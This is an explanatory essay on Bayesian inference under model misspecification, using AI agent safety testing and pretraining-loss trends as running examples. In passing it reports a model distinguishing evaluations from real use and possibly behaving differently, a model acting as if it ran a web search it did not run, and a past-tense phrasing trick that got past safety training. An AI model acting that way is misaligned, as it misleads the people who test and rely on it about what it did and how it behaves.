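# Model misspecification and robust Bayesian methods for reasoning about unprecedented AI risks

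## Bayesian updating and the assumption that one hypothesis is true

Bayesian inference is a method of revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A reasoner lists hypotheses, gives each a probability, and then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each hypothesis predicted the data. The method specifies exactly how to revise the probabilities but not how to choose the hypotheses, and it assumes that one of them is true. Robust Bayesian methods are meant for cases where that assumption is doubtful. It is more doubtful than usual for the risks of advanced AI, because there are no past catastrophes to learn from and no accepted theory to supply the hypotheses.

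The rule takes one line. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / P(D)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The hypothesis space is the full list of hypotheses to which the reasoner gives any probability. P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood across that space, and dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors add up to 1.

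That division makes the posteriors add up to 1 even if every hypothesis on the list predicted the data badly, because the rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. A hypothesis with a prior of zero also has a posterior of zero, since any likelihood times zero is zero.

### The failure rate of a tested agent

Suppose a company wants to give high-stakes tasks to an AI agent, a system that does multi-step work with little supervision. Its engineers consider three possible failure rates: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. They have no reason to favour any of them, so they give each a prior of one third. The agent then completes all 100 of the test tasks they set it.

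If the agent fails one task in 1,000, the chance that it completes 100 tasks without a failure is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The same calculation for the other two failure rates gives the rest of the table.

| Failure rate | Prior | Likelihood of 100 clean tasks | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.905 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.33 | 0.366 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.00003 | about 0 |

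The 100 tasks without a failure nearly eliminate the highest rate and leave odds of about five to two in favour of the lowest. Weighting each rate by its posterior probability, the engineers now estimate a 0.36% chance that the next task fails, about a tenth of their 3.7% estimate before the test.

### What the engineers took for granted

The engineers assumed that the true failure rate was on their list. If it is really 3 in 100, the agent would still complete 100 tasks in a row about one time in twenty, so the clean run would be lucky but plausible. By leaving that rate off their list, the engineers gave it a probability of zero, and no amount of further testing can change that.

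The obvious fix is to consider more failure rates. If the engineers spread their prior evenly over every rate from 0 to 1, the same clean run gives about a 1% chance that the next task fails, nearly three times their first answer. So the first answer was reassuring partly because of which rates they had listed. Even this infinite list leaves out possibilities, because every hypothesis on it assumes that the agent has one fixed failure rate and that tasks fail independently of one another.

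Failures often share a cause. Suppose all the agent's failures come from one hidden condition, such as a faulty software library, that is present in one test session out of ten and makes every task in that session fail. The long-run failure rate is still 1 in 10, but the probability of a session of 100 tasks with no failures is 0.9, not the 0.00003 the engineers calculated. The clean session that seemed to rule out a dangerous agent is therefore almost no evidence against one.

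*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a related case, in which an agent is tested on whether it could complete a dangerous multi-step task. The paper calls a record in which every attempt failed a clean sheet. If one hidden cause with probability r decides every attempt, an agent that keeps its progress gets through two steps in two attempts with probability r. If the attempts were independent, that probability would be r squared. When r is 1 in 100, assuming independence therefore understates the danger by a factor of 100.

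Their calculations also show how much the conclusion depends on conditions outside the record. Suppose a task has four steps, with ten failed attempts recorded at each, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 in 100. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports that confidence for a campaign of up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the limit is only 10 attempts.

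The remaining assumption is that the tests resemble deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) works out how long a developer has to test before the chance of meeting a new type of failure drops below a chosen threshold. The method needs no list of failure types in advance, but its guarantee holds only if the developer draws test tasks independently from the mix that users will bring, or from another mix that differs from it in a known way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their own version of this the transport assumption and point out that the audit does not test it.

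There is good evidence that it can fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked one of OpenAI's models to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of records from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each.

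The same OpenAI team then ran a test closer to deployment. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to predict its rate in deployment. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted rates tracked the real ones well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of the gap to differences between the simulated and real environments. An error of that size would raise the engineers' 0.36% to about 7.5%, which is higher than their estimate before any testing.

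### Misspecified models and open problems

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, and as misspecified if no setting does. In the example, the parameter is the failure rate. The hidden library fault makes the model misspecified because no fixed failure rate with independent tasks would produce the pattern of failures it causes.

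Theorists of AI agents usually ask whether a problem is realizable, the opposite of misspecified. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls a problem realizable if the reasoner's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. A misspecified hypothesis space leaves the true environment out.

Jewson observes that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly in applied work. Some violations do little harm. A poor prior, for example, matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot fix a misspecified model. Another 1,000 tasks in the same test session would outweigh any quirk in the engineers' priors, but the library fault would remain.

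It also matters whether the reasoner could write the missing model down. The statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith drew this distinction in 1994, and Yuling Yao restates it in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019). In a closed problem, the true process is one of the listed models, though nobody knows which. In an open problem it is not on the list and nobody can spell it out, because the task is too hard or because time or expertise is lacking. (Bernardo and Smith also allowed for a middle case, which they called complete: the truth is off the list, but the reasoner can still describe a fuller model of it.)

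Juho Piironen and Aki Vehtari explain in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) that prior probabilities over models fit naturally in the closed setting. They look odd in the open setting, which Mark Steel considers more realistic for economics in his review *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Steel reports that the main objection to averaging in the open setting is that it is hard to see how someone can assign probabilities to a set of models while knowing that none of them is true.

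One answer is to read the numbers conditionally. The engineers' 0.71 is then the probability that the rate is the lowest of the three, assuming that one of the three is correct, the tasks are independent, and the tests resemble deployment. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't give the probability that those assumptions hold.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can enter this calculation. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty about how much weight to give alternative probability models. Misspecification is uncertainty about how a model's probabilities may themselves be flawed.

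The tested agent has all of these. If the engineers knew that it failed one task in 100, they would face only risk. They could expect about one failure in the next 100 tasks, with a 37% chance of none, and could plan or insure accordingly.

The equal priors introduce ambiguity, because they were chosen only for lack of a reason to prefer any others. An engineer who has seen similar agents might put 80% on a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 10% on each of the other rates. After the same clean run, that engineer would put the chance of failure on the next task at about 0.8%, more than double the first figure, though neither engineer has made a mistake. The library fault is a case of misspecification. It would make both calculations wrong, and the two engineers could debate their priors at length without finding it.

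Even specialists mix up doubt about the prior and doubt about the models themselves. Hansen and Sargent's earlier work started from doubt about the models, but in the journal version of their paper, published in 2023, they show that the axioms other theorists based on that work capture doubt about priors. They therefore represent the two separately, with one set of alternatives for the prior and another for the likelihood.

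### Risks without precedent

An agent's failures on routine tasks are easier to assess because engineers can observe and count them. No AI catastrophe has ever occurred, so estimates of its probability draw on theoretical arguments and expert judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, records no standard method for producing these estimates. Even very large tests are little help with rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

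Other dangerous industries have to estimate the chance of accidents they have hardly ever seen. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that estimated the probability of a meltdown by combining estimated probabilities of smaller failures, such as those of individual components. This approach works when engineers can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this condition does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments.

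*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar contrast with medicine. Doctors who worry that a new drug harms the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is; they need to find out how often a given dose causes it. With advanced AI, analysts often cannot name the harm, so they have no defined event to assign a probability to. The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Conventional risk analysis works mainly from the first group, while much of the concern about AI belongs in the other two.

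Small failures can be just as hard to foresee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The report also stresses that the best systems improve significantly from month to month. Even if engineers measure a system's failure rate carefully, hardly anyone may be using that system within months.

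According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), realizability works only if the learner is more expressive than its environment, and it fails once that environment contains agents as powerful as the learner. People who reason about AI systems that may outthink them are in this position. Demski and Garrabrant describe a further complication in *Embedded Agency*. In their example, a map-maker draws the future route of a road, but the builders read the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map under consideration can be right. The readers of AI risk forecasts likewise include the companies and governments whose conduct is being forecast, though they may make a forecast come true as easily as false.

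Updating is still worthwhile despite these difficulties. The OpenAI forecasts were mostly good enough to be useful, and the 100 tasks completed without a failure were evidence against the hypothesis that the agent fails independently one time in ten. But a reasoner also has work to do before and after applying Bayes' rule, and the order matters. The first step is to test the models, because Bayes' rule can produce well-defined posteriors even when all the models are bad. The models that survive may not be the only candidates, so the reasoner reserves some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true. Where the evidence cannot settle a number, as with the two engineers and their priors, the reasoner can use a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution. The company then still has to decide whether to deploy the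 agent, and a set of probabilities may not single out one best choice.

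## Updating when every hypothesis is false, and how to temper it

Suppose the engineers keep testing the agent, and their list of possible failure rates still holds only 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The agent actually fails 3 tasks in 100, independently from task to task. After 1,000 tasks they have seen 30 failures. Bayes' rule now gives odds of about 14 billion to one in favour of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10, and the odds against 1 in 1,000 are longer still. The engineers are now practically certain of a failure rate that is one third of the true one.

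### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive this behaviour in a few lines. The likelihood of n independent observations is a product, which can also be written as the exponential of a sum of logarithms:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × exp[log P(x₁ | h) + … + log P(xₙ | h)]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With many observations, the sum comes close to n times the average value of log P(x | h) under the true process. That average differs between hypotheses only through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts data from the true process:

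KL(h) = average of log[P(x | truth) / P(x | h)]

The divergence is zero if h predicts exactly as the true process does, and it grows as the predictions get worse. Everything else in the average is the same for all hypotheses and cancels when the rule divides by P(D). For large n, that leaves roughly

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × exp[−n × KL(h)]

If the true rate is 3 in 100, the divergence is 0.073 for a hypothesized rate of 1 in 1,000, 0.013 for 1 in 100 and 0.037 for 1 in 10. The two smallest divergences differ by only 0.023, so each task multiplies the odds favoring 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 by about 1.02 on average. Over 1,000 tasks, those odds grow by a factor of about 14 billion.

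R. H. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior converges to the closest hypothesis in this sense. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The usual condition for convergence is that the prior gives some weight to the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which this is not enough.

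"Closest" also has a narrow meaning here, because the divergence doesn't measure the consequences of an error. The rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are each wrong by a factor of about three, in opposite directions, but the overestimate of 1 in 10 would be a much safer mistake for a company deciding whether to deploy the agent.

### Why the stated uncertainty is wrong

Even if a reasoner accepts the closest hypothesis as the best one available, the posterior can be badly wrong about how firmly the data support it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, studied models with a continuous parameter, such as an unknown average. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best estimate as the number of observations, n, grows. The curve's variance is 1/(nV), where V measures how sharply the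 divergence rises on either side of its minimum.

The estimate varies from one dataset to another with a different variance, J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. With several parameters, V and J become matrices and the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two variances agree when the model is correct, because J then equals V, but they generally differ when it is misspecified.

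In the paper's example, an analyst estimates an average and assumes the data have a variance of 1, when the true variance is σ². The analyst's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. More data don't help, because both widths shrink at the same rate, so the interval is still a third of the correct width after a million observations. If σ is below 1, the interval is too wide.

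A reasoner with only a few hypotheses, all of them false, can become extremely confident in one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a reasoner who believes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when it is fair. The two hypotheses are equally wrong. But each head beyond the number of tails multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, so 55 heads and 45 tails turn even odds into odds of about a million to one. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in more than a third of runs of 100 flips.

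### A coin that lands in ever-longer runs

So far the data have come from a stable process. An example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory of learning without realizability, drops that assumption. The reasoner believes that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and considers every value equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the next flip is then (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. (It is also the source of the 1% that the engineers got when they spread their prior over every failure rate.)

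In reality the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, and so on, each run twice as long as the last.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Laplace's probability of heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not come up at all in the next run. It then favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of the new run, and these stretches of error double in length as the runs do. Someone who guessed that each flip would repeat the one before would make only nine mistakes in the first 1,023 flips.

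A coin that alternates between heads and tails is also outside the hypothesis space, but the rule still settles at one half, which is at least the right long-run frequency. The coin with doubling runs has no long-run frequency, because its share of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever. The average in the derivation above therefore never settles, and there is no closest hypothesis to converge to. If heads stands for a completed task and tails for a failed one, the engineers would be most optimistic just before the longest series of failures yet.

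### When averaging favours complicated models

Even when the data are stable and the hypotheses include a good approximation, the posterior can take a very long time to concentrate on it. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of input variables plus random noise. They used Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by the model's posterior probability. Their models had 0 to 50 input variables, and each had a constant noise level across data points.

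In the simulated data, the outcome depended on four variables, so the four-variable model had the right structure. But about half the data points had no noise, with every variable and the outcome equal to zero, while the rest had ordinary noise. The four-variable model was still the best on the list in both Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared error, and its estimate of its own accuracy was correct.

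Although the noise-free points all lay exactly where the best model predicted, the posterior moved towards models with far too many variables. For roughly the first 100 observations, the average squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the method overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took longer when the list went up to 100 variables. When the noise was even across all points, standard Bayesian averaging did very well however many variables the list allowed.

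This happens because Bayes' rule scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, and by that measure the average of many bad models can beat the single best one. Overcomplicated models can all fit the noise-free points while disagreeing elsewhere, so their average imitates uneven noise, which no single model on the list can represent. The average therefore keeps scoring well even though each model in it predicts the outcome poorly.

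It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen" and say that real data need further study. They also found that standard Bayesian averaging is fine if only the logarithmic score matters. Still, their result undermines the common belief that a Bayesian with a wrong model will at least find the best approximation within a reasonable time.

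### What a posterior means without a true model

If no hypothesis is true, a posterior can hardly be the probability that one of them is. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer another reading. They treat the choice of a posterior as a decision, in which the best distribution q over the hypotheses is the one that minimises

(expected loss under q) + KL(q, prior)

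The loss says how badly a hypothesis fits the data. The second term is the divergence of q from the prior, and it penalises moving far from the starting beliefs. The two terms can be combined into a single divergence, between q and the distribution proportional to prior × exp(−loss), plus a constant that doesn't depend on q. Since a divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, the minimum is

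posterior ∝ prior × exp(−loss)

If the loss is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, exp(−loss) is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule. For the engineers' original 100 clean tasks, the total is 3.88 if they keep the prior of one third on each failure rate, and 1.20 if they put all their belief in the lowest rate. The posterior of 0.71, 0.29 and almost zero gives 0.86, the lowest possible total.

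This argument holds even if every hypothesis is false, but it needs a reason to penalise distance from the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bissiri and colleagues argue that a reasoner should reach the same beliefs whether the data arrive all at once or in two batches, and they prove that only this divergence guarantees that.

The argument also lets the reasoner choose a different loss, but this changes what the posterior means. According to *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026), a posterior built on a general loss is a decision rule and does not automatically have the properties of a belief. The paper recommends that anyone who publishes such a posterior state the loss, its weight relative to the prior, how they chose that weight, and whether they mean the posterior as a belief or as a decision rule.

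### Tempering the likelihood

The simplest repair keeps the ordinary likelihood but gives it less influence. Tempering raises it to a power w between 0 and 1:

P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^w

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. In between, n observations count roughly as much as w × n observations would under Bayes' rule.

Suppose the engineers discover that their 100 test tasks were 10 tasks, each in 10 versions that differ only in names and dates. An agent that completes one version will almost certainly complete the other nine, so the record holds about 10 independent results and w should be about 0.1. The likelihood for the lowest rate becomes 0.905^0.1, or 0.990. For the other two rates it becomes 0.904 and 0.349.

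| Failure rate | Prior | Posterior, w = 1 | Posterior, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | about 0 | 0.16 |
| Chance that the next task fails | 3.7% | 0.36% | 2.0% |

The highest failure rate, which the first calculation had almost ruled out, now has a probability of 16%, and the estimated chance of failure on the next task is more than five times what it was in that calculation. If the copies were exact, this would be Bayes' rule applied to ten observations. If they differ enough for the agent to complete some and fail others, the right power is somewhat higher than 0.1.

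A fixed power slows convergence but doesn't stop it. In the case with 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, w = 0.1 reduces the odds favoring a failure rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 10 from 14 billion to one to about ten to one. After 10,000 tasks with the same share of failures, the tempered odds are back at 14 billion to one.

Miller and Dunson proposed a version in which the power falls as the data accumulate. Standard updating conditions on having observed exactly these data. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the weaker claim that the observed data are close to data the model could have produced, where a number α expresses how close. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with

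w = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The data never count for more than α observations, however large n becomes. If the engineers choose α = 11, their 100 tasks count as about 10, and another 900 similar tasks would raise that only to about 11. The posterior therefore never becomes certain, which Miller and Dunson consider appropriate when the data or the model will always have some flaw.

They illustrate the choice of α by testing whether a coin is fair. To tolerate a distortion of about 2 percentage points in the share of heads, they set α to 1,250. With simulated data at 51% heads, the standard posterior eventually rejected fairness, while the coarsened one continued to favour it. At 56% heads, well beyond the tolerance, both rejected it.

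In another simulation, the data came from two groups with slightly skewed distributions, while the model assumed symmetrical ones. The standard posterior added more and more groups as the data grew, but the coarsened posterior stayed at two. The disadvantage of coarsening is that a reasoner who overestimates a model's flaws throws away usable evidence.

### Choosing the power

The engineers could set w because they knew how the tests had been written. More often, statisticians have to estimate it. Jewson's 2026 review describes some methods for choosing w so that intervals contain the right answer at their stated rate, and others for matching the posterior's spread to the spread of results from repeatedly resampling the data. In the example with the wrong variance, w = 1/σ² gives exactly the right width. With several parameters, however, a single w generally cannot correct all the widths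 at once.

Grünwald and van Ommen found that the obvious Bayesian approach, treating w as another unknown and choosing the value that best predicts the data, did not help in their regression problem. It gave a value close to 1, because the misleading average of complicated models predicts well by the logarithmic score. Their alternative, SafeBayes, scores individual hypotheses instead of their average. For each candidate w, it goes through the data in order, computes a tempered posterior from the observations so far, and calculates the expected logarithmic loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the w with the lowest total loss. Bad models can no longer compensate for one another, so a posterior spread over many of them scores poorly.

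In the experiments with uneven noise, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1 and quickly found the right number of variables. When the noise was even, it did slightly worse than standard model averaging. The existing proof that it finds the best hypothesis relies on the strong assumption that there is a limit on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about an observation.

SafeBayes would not have helped the engineers. In a record with no failures, every observation favours the lowest failure rate, so giving the data more weight makes the predictions look better, and the method would choose w = 1. Resampling fails too, because it can only produce more records with no failures. Someone has to look at the tasks themselves, not just the results, to find that they were near-copies.

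### Losses that limit the effect of one observation

Tempering weakens all the data equally, so it is a poor remedy if the problem is one bad observation. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for giving an event a tiny probability has no upper limit. Suppose the engineers' logging software wrongly records one of the 100 completed tasks as a failure. The posterior for the lowest failure rate drops from 0.71 to 0.20, because the error multiplies the odds in favour of 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000 by about 10. If the lowest rate on the list were one in a million, the factor would be about 10,000.

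Robust losses limit how much any one observation can count. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, use a function of the ratio between the probabilities that two hypotheses give an observation. The function stays close to the logarithm when the probabilities are similar but levels off when they are very different, so no observation can count for more than 4. A ratio of 10 counts for about 2.1, compared with 2.3 under the logarithm, and a ratio of 10,000 counts for about 3.9, compared with 9.2. An earlier method built on this function had strong theoretical guarantees but was impractical to compute because it compared every parameter value with its worst-case competitor. Khribch and Alquier replaced the worst case with a smooth average, which made the method about as fast as standard approximations.

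In safety testing, a robust loss that downweights surprising observations protects against recording errors, but it also downweights a real failure that had almost no probability under the leading hypothesis. That failure may be the most important result in the test, so the engineers would do better to investigate it than to simply downweight it.

The other half of Bissiri and colleagues' formula, the divergence from the prior, can be changed too. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, replace it with a divergence that has an upper limit. The posterior can then give probability to hypotheses that had none under the prior, which Bayes' rule never allows. This change gives up the guarantee that the order and grouping of the data make no difference to the result. Someone must also still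 have written a hypothesis down before the posterior can give it any probability.

### Averaging models and stacking them

The methods so far adjust how fast the data move belief between hypotheses. Another option is to look for the combination of models that predicts best, rather than asking which model is right. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) compares this approach, called stacking, with Bayesian model averaging. When none of the models is true, Bayesian model averaging ends up using only one of them, because the posterior converges to the model closest to the truth.

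Stacking leaves out each observation in turn, has every model predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best average score. The weights add up to 1, but they are not probabilities that the models are true.

The paper's main illustration uses data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, with eight candidate models centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Model averaging shifts its weight towards the model centred on 3, whose typical odds over the model centred on 4 are about 22,000 to one after 100 observations. Stacking keeps a mixture and predicts better in all but very small samples. It cannot recover the true curve, though, because no mixture of the eight models produces it.

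Stacking also handles redundant models better than model averaging does. If the analyst adds a second copy of the model centred on 4, model averaging doubles that model's total prior weight and shifts the forecast toward it. The copy doesn't, in principle, change the stacked forecast. This matters when several models share most of their assumptions, as in the ensembles that climate scientists and epidemic forecasters use.

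After 30 failures in 1,000 tasks, stacking would work well for the engineers. Weights of 7/9 on the rate of 1 in 100 and 2/9 on 1 in 10 give a predicted failure rate of exactly 3%, even though 3 in 100 is not on the list. But after the clean run of 100 tasks, stacking would put all the weight on 1 in 1,000, since that model predicted every task best. The estimated chance of failure would then be 0.1%, lower than the 0.36% from ordinary updating. Yao and colleagues warn that the weights can be unstable in small samples. The problem is more serious when the event of interest has not yet occurred, because stacking weights models only by how well they predict what has already happened.

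### What tempering cannot add

Jewson describes this as a new and fast-moving field, and says that a better model would remove many of the problems it addresses. No choice of w can replace such a model, as the library fault from the first calculation shows. Since that fault makes all the tasks fail together in one session out of ten, the engineers might treat their 100 clean tasks as a single observation and set w to 0.01. Their estimate for the next task then rises to 3.5%, close to the 3.7% they held before testing, which is reasonable because the session gave them very little evidence.

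But tasks still fail independently under every hypothesis on their list. Even with w = 0.01, they would put the chance that all 100 tasks fail in the next session at less than 1 in 10^100, when the true chance is 1 in 10. To correct this estimate, they would have to add the shared fault to the list, and they would first need some sign that it was missing.

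## Testing the models before trusting the result

The engineers could have found such a sign in their own records by checking how well their whole list of hypotheses predicted the data. Statisticians have several ways to do this, the earliest of which doesn't require fitting a model.

### Comparing the model with the record

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed testing models with P(D), the term that Bayes' rule uses only as a divisor. In a prior predictive check, the reasoner uses the prior and the likelihood to calculate the probability of each possible result, then sees where the actual result falls in that distribution. Before the first 100 tasks, the engineers' three failure rates gave a clean run a probability of 42%, so that result gave no reason to doubt the model.

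The 30 failures in 1,000 tasks should have made the engineers doubt all three candidate failure rates. Those rates imply about 1, 10 or 100 failures, and together they gave a probability of about 1 in 14 million to a count anywhere from 30 to 50. The enormous odds in favour of 1 in 100 showed only that the other two rates fit the data even worse. The engineers should add the rates in between before they quote any posterior.

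In a posterior predictive check, the reasoner simulates new records from the fitted model and compares them with the real one on a chosen feature. Suppose the engineers run ten sessions of 100 tasks, and the library fault causes every task in one session to fail. With 100 failures in 1,000 tasks, the posterior concentrates near a failure rate of 1 in 10. The simulated records also average 100 failures, so the model passes a check on the total. But it fails a check on the number of failures in the worst session, because only about 2% of simulated records contain a session with 20 or more failures, and the real record has one with 100. The engineers then need to find out what the tasks in that session had in common and write a model in which sessions can differ.

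This check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it. After the original clean run, the posterior probability that another 100 tasks would also be clean is 75%, compared with 42% under the prior.

Sometimes the likelihood is sound but the prior conflicts with the data. Suppose a third engineer considers every failure rate possible but expects about 1 in 1,000, with as much confidence as 1,000 earlier tasks would justify. Under that prior, the probability of 30 or more failures in 1,000 tasks is about one in a billion. After seeing 30, the engineer estimates a rate of 1.55%, halfway between the prior's 0.1% and the observed 3%, which neither the prior nor the data supports. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov, who set out a formal test for this conflict in 2006, advise checking the likelihood first. Here a fixed rate of 3% fits the data well, so the engineer should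 ask where the prior came from. It may describe an older agent or easier tasks.

The most demanding check scores forecasts on data not used in the fitting, usually with the logarithmic score. Suppose the first 500 tasks contain 15 failures, and so do the next 500. After the first batch, almost all of the engineers' posterior probability is already on a failure rate of 1 in 100. A forecaster who projected the 3% rate from the first batch would have given the second batch's result a probability about 700 times as high as the engineers did. Doing that much worse than such a crude forecast is a reason to replace the model, or at least to combine it with others.

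Such scores need comparable outcomes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. Part of that gap may come from the forecast rather than the models, and part from the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and messy real ones.

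### Whether the checks are Bayesian

Box used Bayes' rule to estimate a model's parameters on the assumption that the model is right, and used the model's sampling behaviour to test that assumption. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi went further. They argued that much of what statisticians learn comes from models failing such checks, just as Karl Popper thought science progressed by refuting theories. On this view, Bayesian updating is a way to work out what a model implies, and the reasoner need not believe the model.

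Stricter Bayesians object that improbable data count against a model only if they are more probable under some alternative, a comparison Bayes' rule already makes. Any particular ordering of 30 failures among 1,000 tasks is extremely improbable, even under the true failure rate. John Kruschke argued in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013) that a reasoner who spots a misfit should write down the alternative it suggests and compare the two models by updating.

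For the ten-session record, both camps would end up with a model in which sessions differ. But the engineers would have no reason to write that model until they had looked at the worst session, which favours checking first. The objection still has force, since someone chose to look at the worst session from countless possible features, presumably because they half suspected a shared cause. A check can be run without a fully stated alternative model, but it detects only the kind of misfit someone thought to measure.

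### A break in OpenAI's loss trend

A recent AI case shows how much work remains after a model has failed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Cotra and Denain analysed the figures for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

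A standard scaling law has the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, and C is effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it. A and α are constants. If effective compute grows at a rate g, then

yearly fall in loss = α × g × (L − E)

As the loss approaches its floor, L − E shrinks, so steady growth implies a slowdown. The same law could explain a sevenfold speed-up only if g rose more than sevenfold. The law with a constant g, fitted to the years before 2026, would have failed the check on new data.

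The data are the easiest thing to re-examine, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays several concerns about them. With GPT-4o, OpenAI moved to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for that. The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so it might distort the earlier slope but can hardly explain a break in 2026.

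Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and other material, and found that their scores on the three correlate strongly. That weakens the objection, though OpenAI may train its models differently.

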